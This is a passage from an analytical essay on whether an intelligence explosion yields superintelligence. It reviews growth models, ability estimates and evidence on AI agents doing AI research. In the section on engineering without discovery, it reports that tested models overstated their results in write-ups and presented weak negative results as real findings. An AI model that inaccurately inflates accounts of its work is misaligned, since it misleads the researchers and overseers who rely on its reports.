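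With the median values, most of the acceleration in these results comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than from feedback. The first doubling of software raises the pace by only about 3.5 per cent, and later doublings raise it by less. The estimate of returns could also have fallen below 1 with a slightly different judgement at any step in its derivation. It began at 1.4, from a study of image-recognition software, rose to 4 after adjustments for factors such as improvements in AI's abilities, and came down to 1.2 after other adjustments.

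The assumed limit has an even larger effect. By the model's measure, software has recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would mean a doubling every 11 days. With the median returns and no limit, each doubling would take 3.4 per cent less time than the last, and software would become infinitely good in about 11 months. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns decline with every doubling and reach zero at the limit. From the same starting values, progress then accelerates for only the first sixth of the doublings to the limit and slows down after that.

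They estimate the limit by comparing AI with the human brain. They guess that training the first AI to automate the research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning, or between two and six orders of magnitude more. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than the brain does:

- more training data, which could help by a factor of 10 to 100,000
- more relevant data, by 3 to 10
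- better data, by 3 to 300
- freedom from the brain's physical constraints, by 3 to 100
- combining the traits that make some people more able than others, by 3 to 10
- fundamentally better learning algorithms, by 3 to 30
- better coordination between minds, by 3 to 10

These factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden considered the top of this range extremely high and worried about counting some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

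Critics object that this range is too narrow, because little in the estimate rules out better learning algorithms helping by 300 times, or three million, rather than at most 30. The objection is fair. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty, and they acknowledge that their model understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

The critics are mainly concerned about the top of the range, but the bottom matters more for whether an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence. Every run of the model has room for at least a millionfold gain in efficiency. This excludes from the start the possibility that the current approach to AI stops yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research, so the results can't be evidence against it.

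### Two meanings of r

Ord defines r differently from Davidson and Houlden, though all three treat 1 as its critical value. In Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA^r, r is the exponent of A. Davidson and Houlden define r as the benefit from additional research labour divided by β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.3 for the benefit and 0.25 for β, so their r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. The corresponding value of Ord's r is 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05, so a reader who put 1.2 into Ord's equation would predict a much sharper acceleration than Davidson and Houlden do. In both models, r = 1 means steady exponential growth. At r = 0, progress continues at a constant speed in Ord's equation but has stopped in Davidson and Houlden's model.

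### Starting from the top

Supporters of the conditional have a good reply. Even if self-improvement stops after a limited rise, that is enough for superintelligence if the rise starts from a high enough level. Davidson and Houlden argue that the explosion would start from systems that match top human experts in every part of AI research, and would therefore end with AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad domains. For comparison, they note that progress from GPT-2, an early language model that mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT took three years, and progress from ChatGPT to o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, took another three.

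The sixteen-month example supports this argument. If the first system matches the best human researcher, it ends 21 per cent above that person, even though its gains fade quickly. The argument does not require a precise estimate of the ceiling, as long as the ceiling is above the system's starting level.

The result depends heavily on the starting level, though. If the best human scores 100 and the first system scores 80, the same series of gains ends at 97. The system has to start at 82.4 or higher to overtake the best human.

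Davidson and Houlden's definition allows an intelligence explosion to start with less capable AI than their argument does. It requires AI systems as capable as the researchers they replace, most of whom aren't the best in the world. Davidson and Houlden suggest that such systems would probably match top people at coding but lag behind them in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing. Thirty fast copies of an AI as capable as an average researcher could start an explosion without matching the best researcher's judgement.

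Even so, a ceiling just above human ability would be something of a coincidence. If the ceiling could fall almost anywhere in a very wide range, it would be unlikely to fall in the narrow band between the best human and superintelligence.

A ceiling near human level might be less of a coincidence because language models learn largely from text that people wrote. AI might stay close to that level in fields where it has nothing better to learn from. This limit doesn't seem to apply where AI can practise and check the results. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best in about 25 hours of training. But much cognitive work has no test of success as clear as winning a game of Go.

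### From above to far above

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to estimate how much more capable than people AI would become with a given amount of progress. His median forecast is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he considers one possible use of that gain, which is to run about 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and performing about 7 standard deviations better.

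A standard deviation measures how much people vary. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt assumes that AI starts half a standard deviation below the best humans in AI research and one below them in other research fields, and that it gains about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. He also considers a more conservative model, in which each tenfold increase improves AI's rank among humans by a factor of 20. Once AI is better than everyone, he imagines ranking it against the populations of many Earths.

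| Gain in effective compute | AI research, in standard deviations above the best human | Other research, in standard deviations above the best human | Other research, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.7 | 0.2 | Fifth-best person in the world |
| Thousandfold | 3.1 | 2.6 | Best person from 80 Earths |
| Millionfold | 6.7 | 6.2 | Best person from 640,000 Earths |

A tenfold gain leaves AI barely above the best humans, if at all. That gain might transform AI research, but hardly anyone would call the result superintelligence. A millionfold gain would give AI an advantage of 6 standard deviations, which is larger than the gap between the median member of a profession and the best. That is a strong case for calling the AI "far above" the best humans, at least in research.

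However, the two models imply advantages of different sizes. On a bell curve, the best person from 640,000 Earths is only about 2 standard deviations above the best person from one. Greenblatt prefers the first model for levels beyond the human range, because the rank model implies much slower progress than AI has made at Go. He thinks the rank model may be more accurate near the top of the human range.

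His figure of 1.2 is also uncertain. It comes partly from how much the language model GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in human exams. The gains ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a university entrance test, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. Estimates based on brain size or the game of Go suggest larger gains.

Greenblatt expects the millionfold gain to take AI well outside the human range, but "perhaps not by a huge qualitative margin" on most tasks. He estimates that human variation could extend to perhaps 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, and that the AI would be at about 11. The thousandfold gain, equivalent to three years of progress at the recent pace, would leave the AI at about 8. It would be better than any living researcher, but not obviously better than a person could be.

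These numbers may also overstate how much higher ability helps. The best AI researchers get far more out of their experiments than typical researchers do, which is some reason to expect further gains in ability to matter. But nobody has observed a researcher 6 standard deviations better than the best human. Greenblatt considers it plausible that diminishing returns "bite hard only a bit beyond the human range", even in fields where they are hard to see among people.

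Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's estimate to describe an explosion that begins with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts and ends with 30 million "superintelligent AI researchers". That phrase is reasonable for research, but superintelligence has to extend to nearly all cognitive work. Under the starting-point argument, AI is guaranteed to start at a high level only in the work that the explosion requires. Suppose it starts at the level of the median lawyer, about 5 standard deviations below the best. If it improves at law as quickly as Greenblatt expects it to improve at research, a millionfold gain would put it about 2 standard deviations above the best lawyer, but a thousandfold gain would leave it more than 1 below.

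## Growth in speed, numbers and efficiency without greater ability

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations converts growth in effective compute into growth in ability. Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion have no such conversion. Their AI systems think faster, grow in number or do more work per chip, but nothing in the equations makes them better researchers than the people they replace.

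### Three other explosions

A speed explosion is a runaway increase in the speed of computers, and therefore of the minds that run on them. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) gave an early version of the argument for one. The familiar series of doubling times (two years, one year, six months and so on) comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. The series reaches infinite speed after four years.

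The speed doesn't have to double each time. As Toby Ord explains in his study for Forethought, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a much slower improvement would do. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years, and the nth generation works n² times as fast as the first. All the generations together then take

2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years

If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum grows without limit, and speed never becomes infinite.

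A population explosion, in Chalmers's terms, is a rapid increase in the number of artificial AI researchers. Solomonoff's own model is mostly of this kind. It starts with the world's computer scientists and with machines that each have about the problem-solving capacity of one person. Money buys more machines, the machines help to make computing cheaper, and the same money then buys even more machines. In symbols,

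dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending as a fraction of what it would initially cost to match the human community. Solomonoff chose A so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

If R is 0.1, which he estimated would cost $10 million a year, the community becomes infinite in about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to between four and five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to more than 21. Most of the growth comes very late. With R at 0.1, the community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before it becomes infinite, and a hundred times about six weeks before.

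Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely. He compared the effect to fitting the previous century's great advances into a single year, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and large computers. He introduced the calculation by remarking that some of the most critical capabilities of machines depend on "their being much more intelligent than humans". But he then calculated a number of human equivalents, and the machines in his equations never become more able.

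An efficiency explosion is a runaway increase in how much work AI does per unit of computing power, on tasks it can already do. Such an explosion needs no new chips. A company that doubles the efficiency of its AI can run twice as many copies on the same computers, or perhaps run the same number of copies faster.

| Explosion | What grows | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How fast each system thinks | What it could work out with unlimited time |
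| Population | The number of systems | What each system can do |
| Efficiency | AI work per unit of computing power | The number of chips and the range of tasks AI can do |
| Intelligence | How difficult a problem the systems can solve | Their speed and number |

### Why speed and intelligence can come apart

Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent, meaning that either could happen without the other. Suppose engineers copy a human brain into software and then just run it on faster and faster chips. The copy has the same thoughts as before, only sooner. Suppose instead that each generation of AI takes a year to design the next, which runs no faster but is 10 per cent more intelligent. Intelligence then keeps rising with no increase in speed.

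This independence follows partly from his stipulation that becoming faster does not count as becoming more intelligent. It also means only that either explosion could happen without the other. In practice, each would probably help the other, since working faster lets designers find improvements sooner, and better designers find ways to speed up chips.

Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence diminish, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This is plausible. A government that had to respond to a century of inventions in one year would be in serious difficulty even if no inventor were cleverer than Einstein. That situation would not involve superintelligence under Bostrom's general definition.

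### What insiders and outsiders would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers's article, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual world full of intelligent software. The software minds are insiders, and the people watching from the real world are outsiders. What each group notices depends on how the insiders use extra computing power.

If the inhabitants of a virtual world use extra computing power to speed up everything in it, including their own minds, they notice no change, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they can observe the real world, they see it slow down and eventually stop. Outsiders see the virtual world become too fast to follow. For a while they can record it and watch in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their recording equipment can't keep up. The activity might even look like random noise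 to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one.

Chalmers replied that both groups would probably notice more than this. Some processes would stay at their old speed, so insiders could compare themselves with those. Better algorithms would also change how minds think, and that difference would be visible at any speed. His reply fits real AI research better than the thought experiment does, since a company's AI systems have to deal with customers, chip factories and laboratories that run at the usual pace.

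If the insiders use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, each individual gets no more of it. Hutter concludes that individual intelligence then stays bounded, even if algorithms improve. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that this continues as the society grows. He sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

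Hutter also considers a virtual world with fixed total computing power, and finds an intelligence explosion there implausible even if algorithms improve. This conflicts with recent models of a software-driven explosion, which also hold computing power fixed. His argument gives more reason to doubt infinite intelligence than superintelligence. Fixed computing power limits what any mind can do, but that limit could be far above what today's software achieves.

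His treatment of speed is more persuasive. A mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not has longer to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to what it can learn from a given amount of information. A doctor will probably interpret a blood test better with an hour to think than with a minute, but may do no better with a thousand years than with one year. By then, ordering another test would help more than further thought.

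### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Hutter uses a mathematical definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. Real agents can approach that score but not reach it. At face value, he says, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

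Simple games show why. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player who never lost could not become any more intelligent, even if computers became infinitely fast. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computation. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, on a scale where perfect play scores 1, rises steadily towards 1. Nothing explodes. But if we replace each score I with

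1/(1 − I)

then a program that scored 0.9 now scores 10, one that scored 0.99 scores 100, and perfect play scores infinity. The programs play exactly the same games as before. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, because perfect play doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than play that is very slightly worse.

A maximum would rule out infinite intelligence, but it would rule out superintelligence only if people were already close to it. If people score very low, AI could far surpass them and still be well short of AIXI. If they score high, even AI with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but says he can't rule it out. He also notes that a tiny difference in score might decide which agent prevails, as a fraction of a second can decide a race, though he admits the analogy is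 weak.

### How a measure can reach infinity on its own

Hutter's second chess scale is calculated in the same way as the average time between mistakes. A system that gets a proportion p of its tasks right makes one mistake about every 1/(1 − p) tasks, so this figure is infinite for the perfect letter-sorting machine.

Ord compares an infinite time between mistakes to an infinity in the physics of black holes. In 1916 the physicist Karl Schwarzschild published equations in which a quantity became infinite at a black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and disappears in others. The infinity at the centre remains in all coordinates. An infinite time between mistakes is like the infinity at the edge, because it disappears if we measure the percentage of correct answers instead.

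The point applies to METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

A simple model of the time horizon, which Tadepalli takes from earlier work by Ord, assumes that an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. If the horizon is H, the chance of success at a task of length T is then

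2^(−T/H)

| Time horizon | Success at one-hour tasks | Success at 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | Almost 0% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% | 6.3% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% | 75.8% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

When an AI's horizon rises from 10 hours to 1,000, its success rate at one-hour tasks rises by less than seven percentage points. Its success rate at week-long tasks rises far more, which matters to anyone who wants to hand a project to an AI. But an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI never failed at this kind of task, however long. Ord points out that such an AI might still learn poorly from new experience, need far more examples than a person, or lack creativity. A different AI might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power.

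If an AI could succeed at every task, however long, it would be very hard to deny that it was superintelligent, because those tasks could include a century's work on a superintelligent machine. But the measurements come from much shorter and more routine work. A longer wall takes more hours to build but doesn't require a better bricklayer, and measuring tasks by their length doesn't separate tasks like this from ones that are long because nobody knows how to do them.

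Effective compute can also grow without a matching increase in ability. Ord thinks that unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but that an AI might still do badly where nobody has a clear way to score its answers. A runaway rise in effective compute could therefore reach its limit without making AI more capable than people in every area.

### More labour or better labour

Many recent economic models track AI's efficiency instead of its intelligence, and Ord remarks in an aside that they aren't really models of an intelligence explosion. In a typical one, AI can already do research as well as a person, and the amount of AI research labour is

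computing power × efficiency

In the equations, a millionfold rise in efficiency increases labour a millionfold, as though the company had hired a million times as many researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore considers "labour explosion" a more precise name than "efficiency explosion". He understands why economists prefer this approach, since it avoids the problem of measuring intelligence.

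He also considers these models something of a lower bound. AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and the fastest route presumably involves both. This is a good reason to think real progress could be faster than the models predict, but a weaker reason to expect superintelligence, because a million extra researchers could look for a more intelligent design and not find one.

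Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. They note that this implies explosive growth in the number of AI systems, but implies more intelligent systems only if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows. To estimate whether even the growth in numbers would continue when computing power is scarce, they used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to calculate how easily research labour can replace computing power. A value of 0 means not at all, and a value above 1 means fairly easily. The result was 2.58 when they counted computing power directly. It was about 0 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because those experiments require more computing power as the models grow. The data are too rough to decide between the two results. For instance,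 Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a figure reported for OpenAI in 2024.

### Two requirements for an explosion

Tadepalli tries to improve on models with a single kind of research labour. He separates efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of AI research tasks that it can do. He keeps computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, and shows that a self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

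Efficiency is not enough by itself because different research tasks depend on one another. If AI writes code almost for free but people still have to choose the experiments, the choosing holds everything up. In the model, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half the tasks can raise output at most sixfold, however cheap it is. AI that can do 90 per cent can raise it up to about 370-fold.

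Greater capability raises that limit but adds no labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do more kinds of task without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its research output can at most double.

Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by tasks that only humans can do doubles, for the same doubling of research. Both have to exceed 1, or each round of progress yields less than the next round requires.

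He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold. The estimate is fragile because it combines four measurements of efficiency growth that range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns using METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half of all the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20 per cent and a second would reduce it to 8 per cent. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra computing power, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, well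 above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of runs. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He says the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development. The more robust result is that efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 per cent of runs. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it doesn't test the bottleneck that worries Whitfill and Wu.

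"Capability" has a narrow meaning here. It is the share of existing AI research tasks that AI can do, so its maximum is 100 per cent, when AI can do every research task that people do. The equation is

α = 1 − A^(−μ)

where A is the level of AI technology and μ is how strongly better technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In an explosion, A becomes infinite by a fixed date while α merely approaches 100 per cent, just as the time between mistakes can become infinite while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100.

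Tadepalli treats excellent work on a task as interchangeable with a larger amount of adequate work, so if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, he would count that as a gain in efficiency. He acknowledges that this repeats, within each task, the assumption he criticises in other models. The same explosion in his equations could therefore describe a growing number of competent AI researchers or a series of increasingly brilliant ones. Only the brilliant ones would be individually superintelligent, and they might be so only at AI research.

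### Can quantity replace quality?

Tadepalli's example, in which no number of first-year students can match Alec Radford, suggests that quantity can't replace quality. Chalmers's example suggests the opposite, since he imagines a being that does five years of the Manhattan Project's work in a second.

Both examples could be right, because they start with different people. The Manhattan Project employed some of the best physicists alive, so speeding it up means that people with exceptional abilities work faster. A crowd of first-year students may lack an ability that the work requires. An explosion is therefore closer to Chalmers's example if it starts with copies of the best researchers, and closer to Tadepalli's if it starts with copies of mediocre ones.

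Even exceptional people can achieve only so much by thinking faster. The Manhattan Project, for example, had to build huge plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Chalmers's being would need very fast factories as well as very fast minds, unless it could solve its problem by thought alone.

Having more people helps most when they can make many attempts and recognise a good one. If three million students each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a crucial idea, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. But someone has to find that idea among three million proposals. This is easy if the idea is a proof that a computer can check, and much harder if it is a hunch about which research programme will succeed in five years' time. If each student's chance is zero, adding more students doesn't help. Copies of one AI model would tend to make the same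 mistakes, so three million of them might amount to far fewer independent attempts.

Solomonoff was more optimistic about the benefits of size. In an afterthought to his article, he suggested that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything. Two scientists who work more or less separately produce about twice as much as one. They can do much better if they communicate well, but they communicate mostly through speech, and neither has much access to ideas the other can't put into words.

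Jones's equation, which most recent models use, instead assumes that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Which assumption holds may depend on how the AI systems are organised. A million copies that exchange written messages are like scientists in the same room, and would probably duplicate work too. A single system with a million times the capacity and a shared memory is more like Solomonoff's two experts in one head, though nobody knows whether its productivity would grow as he hoped.

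Supporters of the conditional only need large numbers of AI researchers to produce a more able AI, not to substitute for one. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not beat Kasparov themselves, and a million ordinary AI researchers might similarly build an AI far more able than they are. But designing a more able AI is the kind of work in which Tadepalli thinks exceptional researchers matter most. If the AI workforce is worse than today's human researchers in some way that numbers can't make up for, it could grow enormously and still fail to find the designs it needs. If it is at least as good as they are in every respect, it should find whatever they would have found, and much sooner. An explosion of labour would then lead to superintelligence if human research would have got there anyway, given enough time and the same computing power.

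## Whether skill at AI research brings skill at other work

AI research is a small part of what people do with their minds. To be superintelligent, AI also has to far exceed the best humans at law, medicine, diplomacy and nearly everything else. Chalmers's argument therefore includes a tracking condition, which requires other abilities to rise along with the one that explodes. That could happen if AI research itself demands broad ability, or if AI systems that are good at research train other systems to do other work.

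### How research skill could spread

AI research involves much more than programming. Epoch AI, a research group, divides it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. An AI system that did all six as well as the best people would have abilities much like those that judges and hospital managers need, such as rationing a limited budget, noticing that a colleague's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, and abandoning a failing project.

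But some kinds of work have little in common with any of the six phases. An AI researcher never has to calm a frightened patient or guess whether a trade union negotiator is bluffing. General ability would probably help an AI system learn these skills, but it wouldn't guarantee that the system already had them.

The argument from broad ability also assumes that AI does the whole job of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) used Epoch AI's phases to classify the work of the company's coding agents. The agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. This may understate their role in planning, because a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence. Still, OpenAI reported that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If AI only builds and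 runs what people have chosen, it can speed up research without acquiring much judgement.

Training other systems demands less of the AI researcher, which doesn't have to be good at law to produce a system that is. AI can already do some of this work. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge amount of text. OpenAI advertised that this had saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models doesn't mention it. An AI system that can post-train Luna could presumably post-train a legal model too, if it had suitable cases and some way to tell a good contract from a bad one.

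### Work that is hard to train for

The biggest obstacle is probably telling good work from bad. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best when a program can do the scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to show. Choosing a new research direction is one example.

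If a program takes one minute to test a piece of code, a single computer can grade 1,440 attempts a day. An organisation that funds 20 research programmes, and needs five years to find out whether each was worth funding, gets only 20 grades in that time, and faster computers won't give it more. People or other AI models could grade the funding choices sooner by how sensible they seem, but training would then favour choices that impress the graders, and some of those will be bad.

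Other obstacles are more specific to particular fields. A shortage of training data could limit some skills. For example, a rare disease may have only a few hundred recorded patients. Some knowledge never gets written down. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how she knows. Some experiments are also slow. A trial to find out whether a drug helps patients survive for five years has to last at least five years, however intelligent its designer is.

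AI research could remove some of these obstacles. The number of examples needed to learn a skill depends on the learner, unlike the length of a drug trial, which depends on patients. A trainee lawyer becomes competent after reading a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads, so more efficient ways of learning exist, and looking for them is AI research. If an AI system found one that worked for machines, it could relieve the shortage of data in many fields at once. This seems to me the best reason to expect skill at AI research to lead to skill at other work. However, it depends on AI making fundamental discoveries about learning, which is harder than tuning existing methods.

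### How much AI research AI does now

The length of task that models complete half the time, which METR calls their time horizon, is still growing fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

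The trend in time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by at most 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

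The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. As Ord pointed out, a time horizon can also grow without limit while the kinds of task stay the same. It is therefore a poor measure of breadth.

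Two of METR's newer tasks require more judgement. In one, AI models designed tests of AI ability. METR's staff scored the designs, and none was useful, Newsroom America reports. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the models' judgement may be developing, but late.

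Data from inside AI companies show how agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
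| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026), so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. The gap between 79 and 25 per cent is surprising because engineers can automatically test the code that runs a finished model. Automatic testing makes it easier to train AI for a task, but some tasks that can be tested this way are evidently still hard for AI.

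Benchmarks also overstate how reliably agents do real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time on benchmarks with the length inside companies. His figures imply that agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmark scores for the same models suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam considers. But benchmarks favour clear-cut work that a program can score, and research at an AI company is much less clear-cut.

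In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In an earlier experiment, the company compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's judgement matched the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Choosing a next step takes judgement, but much less than choosing the project does.

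### Engineering without discovery

An AI system that made fundamental discoveries about learning would do more for other fields than one that quickly carried out other people's ideas. So far, AI has been much better at carrying out people's ideas than at making such discoveries.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so they were not really inventing it.

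Agents do better when the aim is to improve a number. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access search for faster ways to train a small language model. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company reports that its agents exceeded the human baseline. But none produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled ones researchers had already published.

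Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

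The agents did all the engineering without human help. They understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the money unspent.

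The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same issues that the human authors later did. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, when a good researcher would have designed a better experiment.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Other AI-written papers have done better in blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues reply that blind review is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated. Developers can also submit many cheaply generated papers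 and report only the ones that get in. These are good reasons not to rely on one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and the agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

If faster engineering is enough to start an intelligence explosion, AI could start one by becoming excellent at coding and running experiments, while remaining a poor judge of anything that a program can't score. If an explosion requires good judgement about which ideas to pursue, it can't begin until AI has that judgement. An AI system that could recognise a promising idea years before the results came in would have an ability that is also useful in business, politics and science. If the weaknesses that currently hold back automated research really are bottlenecks, they are therefore a reason to expect any explosion to involve AI with a broader range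 of abilities.

### Results in other fields

AI is already extraordinarily good at some work outside AI research, including mathematics. In a December 2026 analysis, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open math problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI's results also cover different kinds of problem. Counterexamples, which a computer can look for by searching through enormous numbers of cases, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

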